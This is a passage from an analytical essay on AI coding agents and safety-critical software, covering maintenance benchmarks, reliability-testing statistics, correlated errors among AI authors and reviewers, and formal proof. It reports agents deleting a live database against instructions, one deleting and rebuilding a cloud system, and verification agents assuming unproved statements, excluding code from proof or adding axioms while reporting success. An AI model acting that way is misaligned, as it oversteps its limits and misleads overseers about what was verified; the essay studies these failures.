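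*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used longer histories, averaging 71 successive changes over 233 days. It measured how often an agent got through a whole task without ever breaking a test that had passed before. Most of the 20 models managed this in fewer than a quarter of tasks, and only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half. The measure is strict because it counts a break even if the agent repairs it in the next round. Newer models from each company always did better than older ones, with the largest gains among those released in 2026.

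Neither result shows whether AI-written code is itself hard to maintain or whether the agents leave faults behind. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these two explanations in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They took 100 sequences of three changes from Python projects and had an agent attempt each later change twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the agent's own. The task, the agent and the hidden tests were the same both times.

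Agents completed 33.6% of the later changes with all earlier tests still passing when they started from the developers' code, and 19.6% when they started from their own. In two-thirds of cases, the agent's own code was failing an earlier test when the new task began, and agents fixed everything in only 1.9% of those cases. When the starting code passed all its tests, agents completed 57% of changes from their own code and 54% from the developers', a difference small enough to be chance.

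This is fairly good news for safety-critical work, where engineers normally run the old tests before accepting a change. A company that refused every change with a failing test would block most of the damage Pan and colleagues measured. But the projects were small, typically 1,744 lines, and three changes are very few compared with decades of service. Chen and colleagues also found that all 20 models scored worse than the original developers on a maintainability index, even on tasks the models had solved. Code that is harder to maintain could cause problems after 70 changes that don't appear after three.

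The agents used GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, neither among the strongest models of late 2026. They failed most changes even when they started from code written by humans, so the larger problem was still getting each change right.

Nearly all this evidence concerns Python, whereas much safety-critical code is in C. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) covers 212 changes to open-source C projects, typically of 4 to 15 lines. Depending on the model, 2 to 32 of the AI versions (1% to 15%) did not compile. The compiler catches all of these failures, so they take time to fix but don't make the software less safe.

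### Why few reverts do not show safety

Results from real work at one company look much better than the benchmark results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reverted, or undid, did not rise.

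This is good evidence that AI did not give the firm a large amount of obviously broken code. People chose the tasks and reviewed the results, which the benchmarks leave out. Still, if the share of changes reverted stays the same while the number of changes doubles, the number of reverts doubles too. On a product where each faulty change could injure someone, that number matters more than the percentage.

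A revert also requires somebody to notice the fault, trace it to a particular change and decide that undoing it is the best fix. Developers often write another change instead, which doesn't add to the revert count. Faults that appear only in rare conditions may not show up for years. The Therac-20's software error only blew fuses, so nobody had an obvious reason to revert a software change. The navigation code reused in Ariane 5 had a perfect record on Ariane 4 but failed on the new rocket.

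A better way to measure AI's performance on safety-critical software would be to track AI-written and human-written changes through the same reviews and into service, and count the serious faults in each group by how they were found. This would take years for products that change slowly.

### Losing the reasons

The people who left the explanation out of Ariane's code knew it, but with AI-written code, there may be nobody who ever knew the explanation. *Beyond Code*, a workshop report for the Computing Research Association (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), concludes that when a system is "generated rather than authored", the reasons behind its design are entirely lost. Developers then lose the ability to step in by hand, and later teams inherit software they cannot safely change.

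"Entirely" is too strong, since the report gives the judgement of experts at a workshop and does not measure how much is lost. An agent can also write down its reasons in very little time, which hurried engineers often fail to do. Pan and colleagues started every task in a fresh session, so the agent had only the code to go on and no memory of its earlier work. It still did as well with its own code as with the developers', as long as the old tests passed.

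It is hard to know whether a written reason is the true one. An AI's explanation of why a check is unnecessary may sound convincing but have no evidence behind it. On Ariane 5, the comment "This value cannot exceed 32,767" would have been useless without the words "on Ariane 4's flight path", which would have shown the next engineer what to check. Burns and colleagues recommend recording how each requirement developed and why people made each choice. For decisions that affect safety, someone would also have to confirm the reason when it is written, while the evidence is still available.

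### Harm and outages so far

The best-known accidents with coding agents came from actions an agent took on a live system, not from hidden faults in code it had written. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from Replit had deleted his live database after he told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive acknowledged the deletion, so the cause is well established. Lemkin later recovered the data.

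The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption to one of the company's cloud services in December 2025 by deleting and rebuilding the system it was working on. Amazon called this user error, because an engineer had given the agent broader permissions than intended. Both accounts can be true, since the permissions let the agent act and the agent then used a destructive method to do its job.

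Neither incident hurt anyone, and none of the studies above records an injury from AI-written code. Burns and colleagues write that tired reviewers miss faults in AI-generated code and that these faults are already causing security breaches, but they give no example.

A record this short is weak evidence of safety. Products with strict approval rules take years to reach the public, so few of them can yet contain much code from recent models. An investigator would also have to show that a software fault caused the harm and that an AI wrote the faulty code. Finding the fault can be slow, as it was with the Therac-25, and tracing it to an AI is impossible if nobody recorded who or what wrote the code. Zinovyeva and colleagues advise companies to log the prompt, the context, the model and the results of every check. Without such logs, an accident caused by AI-written code would be recorded as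 an ordinary software fault.

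## Can testing show that code is safe enough?

If enough successful tests could show that a program was safe, it would matter much less who wrote it or whether anyone remembered the reasons for its design. Some programmers already work this way. In July 2026 Robert C. Martin, who wrote *Clean Code*, said that he no longer read what his AI agents produced and relied on a long series of tests and quality checks. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) reports that Martin has since changed his approach somewhat, but defends the general idea because reading code never caught every fault either. That is reasonable for ordinary software, but nobody can run enough tests to show that software is safe for the functions whose failure would be most dangerous.

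### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails dangerously λ times per hour on average. Its chance of running for n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). After n hours without a failure, engineers can ask how high λ could be before such a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The boundary is where

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a program runs for n hours without failing, the 95% upper bound on its hourly failure rate is about 3/n. A thousand hours without a failure show only that the program fails less than about once in 333 hours. Showing that it meets aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one unit. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

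The 95% means that a program exactly at the limit would have a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that a program which passed is good enough also depends on what engineers had reason to believe about it beforehand.

Two 1993 papers set out this limit. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, examined ways around it and found none that worked for flight control. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini, reached the same conclusion by examining what a run without failures lets us predict. Using a simple model that assumes no prior knowledge of a program's reliability, Littlewood and Strigini found that a program that has run for t hours without failing has only a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing.

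Even if a critical system meets the billion-hour requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of one such failure in that system, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The requirement is therefore sensible, but testing cannot show that a program meets it.

### Fleets and simulators

Running many copies at once shortens the wait:

| Failure rate to show | Clean hours needed | 1 unit | 100 units | 10,000 units |
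|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,400 years | 34 years |

Butler and Finelli thought that budgets would rarely allow more than ten test units. Larger fleets are usually products already in customers' hands, so the evidence arrives after the decision to release them. Even a large fleet may not provide enough evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) reports more than 62 million flights for the Airbus A320 series. If a single version of its software had flown all of them without a failure, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 20 million flights.

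Simulation helps most with functions that rarely act. Butler and Finelli considered a program that had to have a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, with each input taking a tenth of a second to test. Testing would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce one failure if the program handled ten inputs a second, as flight controls do, but only 1.3 years if it handled one input a day.

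An emergency reactor shutdown is a favourable case for testing because engineers count its failures per demand. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft British nuclear guidance against assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Showing that rate takes 30,000 demands without a failure, or three weeks of simulation at one minute per demand. Such a modest figure can be acceptable because a nuclear plant has other, separate protections.

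Computing has become much cheaper since 1993. A million simulators running at normal speed would get through three billion hours in about four months. The harder problems now are making simulated inputs occur about as often as they would in real use, including combinations that arise once in hundreds of millions of hours, and determining whether each output was right.

The Therac-25 shows how easily a simulation could miss a fatal fault. At Tyler, the fault appeared when an operator corrected an entry within about eight seconds. A simulation in which the operator always took ten seconds could have run for a billion hours without triggering it.

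### Restarting the count

When engineers repair a fault found in testing, they create a different program. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, which may be far worse than the old one. They saw no way to gain confidence in a repair by testing except to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

With reliability growth models, testers don't have to start again after each repair. They fit a curve to the lengthening gaps between failures and extend it, usually on the assumption that repairs work. But the returns from further testing diminish. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system whose estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units. Returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures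 show up early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

An AI agent that writes, tests and repairs its own code may remove the common faults in an afternoon, but it can't repair a fault that no test has triggered.

Faster maintenance also leaves less time to gather evidence about each version. If an AI updated a product every month and 10,000 units ran day and night, each version would accumulate 7.3 million hours of operation. If there were no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 400 times aviation's limit. Engineers could argue that a small change leaves most of the earlier evidence valid, but the old tests cannot show this, so they would need to analyse the change.

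### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, makes the same calculation for self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

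That is the minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. If self-driving cars were 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it. For injuries, which are much more common, the same comparison would take 161 million miles.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million driverless miles, nearly the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock considered impractical to drive before release. Waymo accumulated this evidence while already carrying passengers, and it changed the software along the way. At 4 million miles a week, the 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years, so Waymo's record provides much more evidence about injuries than about deaths. A larger improvement over human drivers would take fewer miles to show.

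### What must engineers believe before testing starts?

Besides test results, engineers know how a program was designed and checked, and how similar programs have performed. Bayesian inference uses this knowledge to form a prior belief about the failure rate, then updates that belief with the test results. But it requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody has. Choosing a convenient probability curve adds assumptions, and when a test produces no failures, those assumptions can largely determine the answer.

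Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply to self-driving cars, an engineer needs to state only something like "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is no higher than ε". The method then considers every prior belief that fits the statement and uses the one that leaves the least confidence after the tests. If θ is the engineer's initial confidence and p the required limit, the worst case puts θ at exactly ε and all the rest just above p, where a bad program is hardest to tell from a good one. After n clean hours, the confidence that the program meets the limit is at least

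θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

Suppose the engineers aimed for a failure rate ten times lower than the limit and want to end up 95% confident that the program meets it. The testing they need depends on how sure they were at the start that they had hit their target:

| Initial confidence | Limit of 10⁻⁴ per demand | Limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 demands | 3.3 billion hours |
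| 80% | 17,300 demands | 1.7 billion hours |
| 90% | 8,300 demands | 830 million hours |
| 94% | 2,100 demands | 210 million hours |

Good prior evidence saves weeks of testing for the shutdown system. But an engineer who is already 94% sure that flight controls are safe enough would still have to test one unit for 24,000 years to become 95% sure. Any test that a manufacturer could realistically run would barely change the engineer's confidence.

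Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the initial confidence on how many similar systems, checked in similar ways, turned out to be free of safety faults. Littlewood and Strigini show how to calculate confidence from such a record. If we knew nothing about a method beforehand and it has succeeded all n times, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes give 90%, and 18 give 95%.

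An AI could write 18 programs in a day, but each counts as a success only if it met the required failure rate. At 10⁻⁹, confirming even the first would take decades of service across a very large fleet. Earlier successes are also evidence about the next program only if it resembles them, and a new AI model may make different mistakes from the old one.

Regulators can ask for less confidence at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* describes how an aircraft type might initially need only enough evidence to cover its first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. If no failures occurred, that record would then support another six months with a larger fleet. This is a practical way to gather evidence, but the first passengers bear a risk that nobody has measured well.

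Whether testing can show that code is safe enough also depends on old evidence remaining relevant. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example of a vehicle that moves to a less demanding setting. After 200 scenarios there without a failure, the confidence that it fails in fewer than one scenario per 1,000 is 84%. Including 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises that confidence only to about 90%, and adding more would hardly help, because doubt remains about whether the two settings are comparable.

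### Programs that fail together

AI makes it easy to write several versions of the same function. In N-version programming, a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. The majority answer would then be far more reliable than any single version, and engineers could test each version separately.

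In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified system that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs.

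Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 127 times if their failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

The students had not copied from each other, and joint failures often involved programs from both universities. The students had made the same mistakes in geometry. To check whether three points lay in a straight line, some programs tested for an angle of zero but not 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had been used in an earlier experiment. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others, so programs can fail on the same inputs even if their authors never influenced each other.

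*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 23 AI models working through five coding tools. The agents wrote 69 programs in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of them passed all 200 tests. When those 48 were run on a million new inputs, 27 never failed. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

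Most of the faulty programs contained the same error. The specification required programs to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, but the agents wrote code that calculated the circle passing through all three points, which is sometimes larger than necessary. The error appeared in all three languages and with several companies' models.

Majority voting still helped. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 across all possible groups of three. But one very bad program caused more than half of the failures by individual programs, and voting mostly removed outliers like that one and did much less to reduce the shared error. At the 95th percentile, a single program failed 429 times per million inputs and a group of three failed 419 times.

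All 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the initial tests had no failures, so using only Codex would have worked better here than voting, but engineers would have needed to know in advance that it was the best author. Even a million inputs without a failure only put the upper bound on the failure rate at three per million. A flight-control program handling ten inputs a second processes a million in about 28 hours.

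### When one AI reviews another

Sharing mistakes also weakens review. Suppose two reviewers miss serious faults with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, which is zero if they are unrelated. The chance that both miss the same fault is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this formula to study 15 open AI models judging whether statements were true. The correlation between two models' errors averaged about 0.25 when they gave their verdicts in text. If reviewers of code were equally alike, a second one would help much less than it seems to:

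| Each reviewer misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, with correlation 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.26% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.025% |

If two reviewers each miss 0.1% of faults and their misses are independent, adding the second reviewer cuts the number of missed faults by a factor of 1,000. If their misses have a correlation of 0.25, adding a second, equally good reviewer can't cut the number by more than a factor of four, however good both are.

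Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit from using models from different companies. When they read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the judgements, that share rose slightly. They also cite Kohli's finding that a panel of nine leading models provided about two votes' worth of independent information.

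Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors. These studies covered factual and multiple-choice questions, so the correlation for code review could be higher or lower than 0.25. Errors are probably more correlated when an AI reviews code from its own model family than when two models judge a statement that neither wrote.

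Testing cannot verify the assumption that programs fail independently either. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, engineers could test for 100 years and most likely never see it happen.

Two programs can still usefully check each other. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 in which two programs controlled the flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if they disagreed, leaving the crew to land with backup procedures. In a Swedish railway system, disagreement turned the signals red. Such designs catch every error that the programs don't share, but they need a safe state to fall back on. An aircraft's main flight controls don't have one, because they can't switch off during flight.

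### Evidence and dates

Benchmarks have the same limit as operating hours. A perfect score on 1,000 representative tasks shows only that an AI's author error rate is probably below 0.3%. The unchecked change that could cause a $100 million loss required a rate of at most one serious fault in 100,000. Showing such a low rate would take 300,000 tasks without a single fault, all scored correctly, and no existing benchmark is close to that.

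A forecast based on benchmarks can therefore estimate when AI will be good enough, but the date when anyone can demonstrate this depends on what the code does. For a shutdown system with a limit of 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, a few weeks of realistic simulation could be enough. For a device with a limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, a trial of 100 units could finish in four months. For aircraft software with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, faster progress in AI hardly shortens the wait, because testing still depends on how quickly aircraft accumulate flight hours.

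People who write flight software cannot pass such a test either. The avionics standard requires evidence of correctness instead of a failure rate because, as Littlewood and Strigini note, its drafters did not trust any method of estimating one. Requiring three billion failure-free hours only of AI would hold it to a standard that no human programmer has met.

When AI will reliably write the most critical code therefore depends on which other evidence regulators will accept from it. Designers can also make safety depend less on the software by adding a simple, separate monitor, which is easier to test than the program it watches. Mathematical proof could provide stronger evidence about the code itself, because it can cover every input the specification allows, including those that would take 100,000 years to appear in testing.

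## Can machine-checked proof replace testing and review?

Machine-checked proof can spare engineers the billions of hours of testing that the most critical code would otherwise need, and most line-by-line code review. People still have to check that the specification is right, and they still have to test the finished product because the proof's assumptions may not hold in the real machine.

### Proving a small function

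The specification of a function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list has two parts. No number in the list can be larger than the result, and the result must be in the list. A function could satisfy only the first part by returning some enormous number every time, or only the second by returning any number in the list.

The code remembers the first number, reads the rest one at a time, and switches to a new number whenever it finds a larger one. To prove that this works, an engineer writes down a statement that stays true throughout, called a loop invariant. Here the invariant is that the remembered number is in the part of the list read so far and that nothing in that part is larger. The proof then goes as follows:

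1. At the start, the code has read only the first number and remembers it, so the invariant holds.
2. If the invariant holds before the code reads a number, it also holds afterwards. A larger number replaces the remembered one, and a smaller or equal one changes nothing.
3. At the end, the code has read the whole list, so the invariant is now the same as the specification.

These steps cover lists of every length. Suppose a programmer had started by remembering zero instead of the first number. Tests on lists of positive numbers would all pass, but the function would return zero for a list containing only −5 and −3. The proof would fail at step 1, because zero might not be in the list.

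A program checks each step and accepts or rejects the proof. In proof assistants such as Rocq, Lean and Isabelle, the author spells out the argument and a small core program checks it. Dafny, Verus and SPARK are more automatic. The programmer writes the specification and invariants beside the code, and a solver searches for the rest of the proof.

### Why an unreliable AI can write reliable code

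Nobody has to trust the author of a machine-checked proof, because the checker rejects invalid proofs. An AI whose proof is rejected can try again. If only one in 100 attempts succeeds, the failed attempts use computing time but don't make the code less safe.

Letting an agent retry until its code passes is riskier when tests are the only check. Suppose 1% of an agent's attempts are correct, and 0.1% are wrong but pass every test. If the agent keeps trying until the tests pass, about 9% of the programs it delivers will be wrong. If a better agent is right half the time and 0.1% of its attempts are also wrong but pass, about 0.2% of its delivered programs will be wrong. A sound proof checker never accepts a program that violates its specification, so with one in place even the weaker agent would deliver no such programs.

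Machine-checked proof raises d, the share of faults that checks catch in the break-even formula, to nearly 100% for code that departs from its specification, but not for mistakes in the specification itself. A weak specification becomes more dangerous when an agent can retry until the checker accepts its work, because the agent may end up writing the easiest program the specification allows.

### What proof cost before AI

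The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls memory and keeps other programs apart. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, reports verifying 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, with 200,000 lines of proof. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, but the proof took 20, including nine spent on tools and methods that later projects could reuse. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) calculates that this comes to 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code.

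Testing and early use had uncovered 16 defects in the seL4 kernel's C code, and the proof uncovered another 144. The kernel's developers report that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since they completed the proof in 2009. They have found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the code that starts it up. This is the project's own account, but the kernel has been in use for more than a decade.

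Changing the code could require a lot of new proof work. One small, self-contained feature took a day to design and write and less than a week to prove. Another change, affecting under 5% of the code, took about a person-year to re-verify because it broke assumptions throughout the kernel.

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the original program does. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers with randomly generated programs for three years and reported more than 325 bugs. They spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and by early 2011 its development version was the only compiler in which they could no longer find a case of wrong machine code.

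Ordinary compilers also improved. GCC, a widely used unverified compiler, made one such error in a later run of a million random programs and none in a second run of the same size. Heavy testing can therefore make unverified software very good, but CompCert's proof also covers programs that the tests never generated.

### What AI can prove now

AI scores well when people supply most of the work and badly when it has to produce everything, including the specification.

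| What the AI must write | Benchmark | Best single result | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing proof hints | DafnyBench, 782 programs | 89% | 2025 |
| Code and proof, in Dafny | Tasks from the vericoding study | 76% | 2025 |
| Code and proof, in Verus | Tasks from the vericoding study | 31% | 2025 |
| Specification, code and proof, in Rust | Part of VeriContest, 687 problems | 8% | 2026 |

The DafnyBench record was about 68% when the benchmark appeared, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). The two middle rows are GPT-5's results in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025). The last row is from *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), in which Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues tested their own system. They cite 5.5% for GPT-5.5 on the same problems, though the two systems had different numbers of attempts. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty,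 so the need to write a specification explains only part of the drop.

The 2025 scores are out of date, and finding proofs is no longer the main obstacle for AI. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that leading systems prove more than 90% of the olympiad-level statements in the mathematics benchmark miniF2F.

AI agents have also verified a whole operating-system kernel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a proof of xv6, an MIT teaching system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. Agents wrote most of the proof, which has 1.6 million lines, about 240 for each line of the kernel. The project took 102 days. Even if both researchers worked on it every day, they spent less than one person-year on it, compared with 20 person-years for seL4's proof.

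The comparison makes AI look somewhat better than it should. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on proof methods and hardware models that didn't exist in 2009, and their theorem leaves out some things that seL4's covers. They also guided the agents closely, with prompts that totaled three times the length of their paper.

The proof covers several processor cores running at once, in every possible order of events. During the work, the researchers found ten bugs in the kernel, one in a program that runs on it, and two in the hardware model and its translation. One kernel bug was a timing fault like the Therac-25's. A process deleting a file briefly held no locks, so another process could interfere before it finished. The agents were poor at working out which part of the kernel should control which shared data, but they were good at writing the proofs once people had settled that.

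Maintenance also took much less work. Every change to the kernel's source altered the machine code that the proof covered, and each time an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours. Changing the specifications took longer because many other files depended on them.

AI agents can already do some of this in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for proof and used in high-integrity industry. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes encryption and communication software that agents wrote in SPARK. The collection has nearly 78,000 lines, a small part of them written by people. Tobias Philipp, who works for the German security company secunet, estimates that it needed 20 to 40 times less human effort than verification by hand. He bases this on a single component, which took about six hours of supervision, while a comparable one took a junior developer six weeks. For most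 of the code, the proofs show only that it won't fail in certain ways, such as through numerical overflow or reading outside a list, not that it computes the right answer.

### FORGE and safety-critical software

FORGE, the pipeline Wei and colleagues built for robot controllers, is aimed at safety-critical software. It reached verified code in only two or three rounds. To test whether the proof tools were responsible, the researchers repeated the experiment with those tools' results hidden from the agent, which could still see compilation and translation errors. All 15 of these runs ended with code that failed at least one of the three verifiers.

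FORGE's guarantee is narrower than "verified" suggests. It derives its mathematical models from the AI's own Java code, and much of what it proves is that the controller follows consistent rules and never gets stuck. A separate check confirms that each written requirement has some matching code, but not that the code fulfils it. A robot could pass these checks and still turn too late to avoid a wall. Certification would also require showing that the translation from Java always preserves the program's meaning, which Wei and colleagues haven't done.

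AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, already advertises GNAT Foundry as a product that combines AI-written code with SPARK proof. Its November 2026 post, *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, claims that the product "proves every line". As Philipp's project shows, a buyer would need to ask what the product proves about each line, since a proof that code is free from overflow is much weaker than a proof that it behaves correctly.

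### Kleppmann's prediction

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He expected AI to make proofs far cheaper and thought people would want proofs of AI-written code so they wouldn't have to review it. He suspected the main obstacle would soon be persuading engineers that the method had become practical.

A year later, Kleppmann looks right that verification would take less human work, since the xv6 and SPARK projects both needed far less than earlier ones. But verification is not yet mainstream. Wei and colleagues still described its industrial use as limited in 2026. This doesn't refute Kleppmann, because he gave no date beyond "the foreseeable future".

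He also foresaw that the difficulty would move to the specification, but he thought that letting AI help write it was a manageable risk. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) suggests that he underestimated the problem. The researchers wrote formal specifications for 500 real faults in open-source software and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to repair the faults. It repaired 85% without a formal specification and 95% when given a correct one. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. Many of its specifications failed the researchers' audit, usually because they covered only part of the required behaviour.

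### When the specification is wrong

A proof is only as useful as the specification behind it. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should find the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the result is not negative. A program that always returns zero meets that specification, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

They also reran another group's published pipeline on simple programming tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those contained no statement of what the result should be. For those programs, the verifier had confirmed little more than that they were well formed and would finish. The pipeline used ordinary tests to check for correct behaviour, so the programs weren't necessarily wrong, but calling them verified would mislead a buyer.

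One system required every program to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11% of its programs with valid proofs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 15% failed on another, which is less than one nine (90%) of reliability.

Even specifications that researchers prepare carefully can contain mistakes. In *AxDafny* (2026), an AI review of 250 specifications for programming problems flagged 14 that needed correcting before the benchmark's release.

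Testing can catch errors that proof misses, as Philipp's project shows. An agent writing software for secure connections swapped two fields in the calculation of an encryption key. Every proof still succeeded because nobody had specified the order of the fields. When Philipp tested the program against OpenSSH, a separately written program for the same job, the opening exchange appeared to work, but the first encrypted message failed.

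An agent may also get its proof accepted by proving less than it was asked to. When one of Philipp's agents couldn't prove some statements, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. After he banned this, the agent excluded parts of the code from proof. An agent working on xv6 failed to notice a bug, and changed the kernel and added an unproved axiom to get around it.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich nearly missed a larger gap. Their theorem about crashes assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it didn't show that a user's files would survive one. An agent had noted this assumption in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished.

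Engineers can guard against some of these problems easily. They can keep the specification in files that the agent may not change and have a program list every unproved assumption. They can also test the specification on programs known to be wrong. Ma and colleagues required each of their specifications to reject the original faulty code and most of the versions they made by deliberately changing one operation in the correct code. A specification that accepts any non-negative number would fail such a test, but none of these measures can find a requirement that nobody has thought of.

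### Hardware, timing and tools

Proofs about software rely on a mathematical model of the machine, and that model can be wrong. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what its developers assume, including that the hardware works and that about 340 lines of assembly code on one processor family and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. The list gives engineers specific things to test. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared their hardware model with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated chip. Through their proof, they also found that xv6 relied on a setting that was on by default in its usual emulator but off in hardware that followed the official specification.

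Writing assumptions down might have saved the first Ariane 5. A SPARK prover would not have accepted the number conversion that caused the failure until someone stated a limit on the rocket's horizontal speed. The Ariane 5 team would then have had an explicit condition to check, instead of an unrecorded fact about Ariane 4.

A correctness proof may not show that software will respond in time. The xv6 theorem restricts what the system may output but doesn't guarantee that it will output anything, so a frozen system would satisfy it. A brake controller with the same kind of proof could still fail to brake. The seL4 proof does establish that every request to the kernel finishes, but not how soon, and a brake has to respond within a few milliseconds. Engineers must prove or measure the response time separately for the processor they use.

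The tools can also contain errors. A fault in the proof checker could make it accept a false proof, though the core of a good checker is small and many people use it. A faulty compiler is a more practical worry. Philipp's proofs cover the source code, which an unverified compiler then turns into machine code. CompCert reduces this risk for C programs. The xv6 proof avoids it by covering the machine code directly, as do seL4's proofs on some processors.

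### MCAS: correct code for an unsafe requirement

The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. In October 2018 and March 2019, a sensor gave falsely high readings, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the crews lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

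MCAS did what its design required. If its specification had been "when the reported angle exceeds the limit, move the nose down by a set amount", an AI could have written code to meet it and proved the code correct, and both aircraft would still have crashed.

A safer requirement would have been "never push the nose down unless the aircraft's actual angle is too high". The software receives only the sensor's reading, so nobody could have proved that the software met this requirement without assuming the reading was accurate. A reviewer could then have seen that one broken sensor would make the assumption false, and the FAA doesn't allow any single failure to bring an aircraft down. Formal verification can expose unsafe assumptions like this, but only if somebody first writes a requirement about the aircraft and not just about its sensor readings.

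The Therac-25 fault at Tyler was a much better candidate for proof. It is easy to state the requirement that the beam stay off unless its settings match the equipment in front of it. The Tyler program violated that requirement, so any attempt to prove that the program met it would have failed.

### How proof changes the forecast

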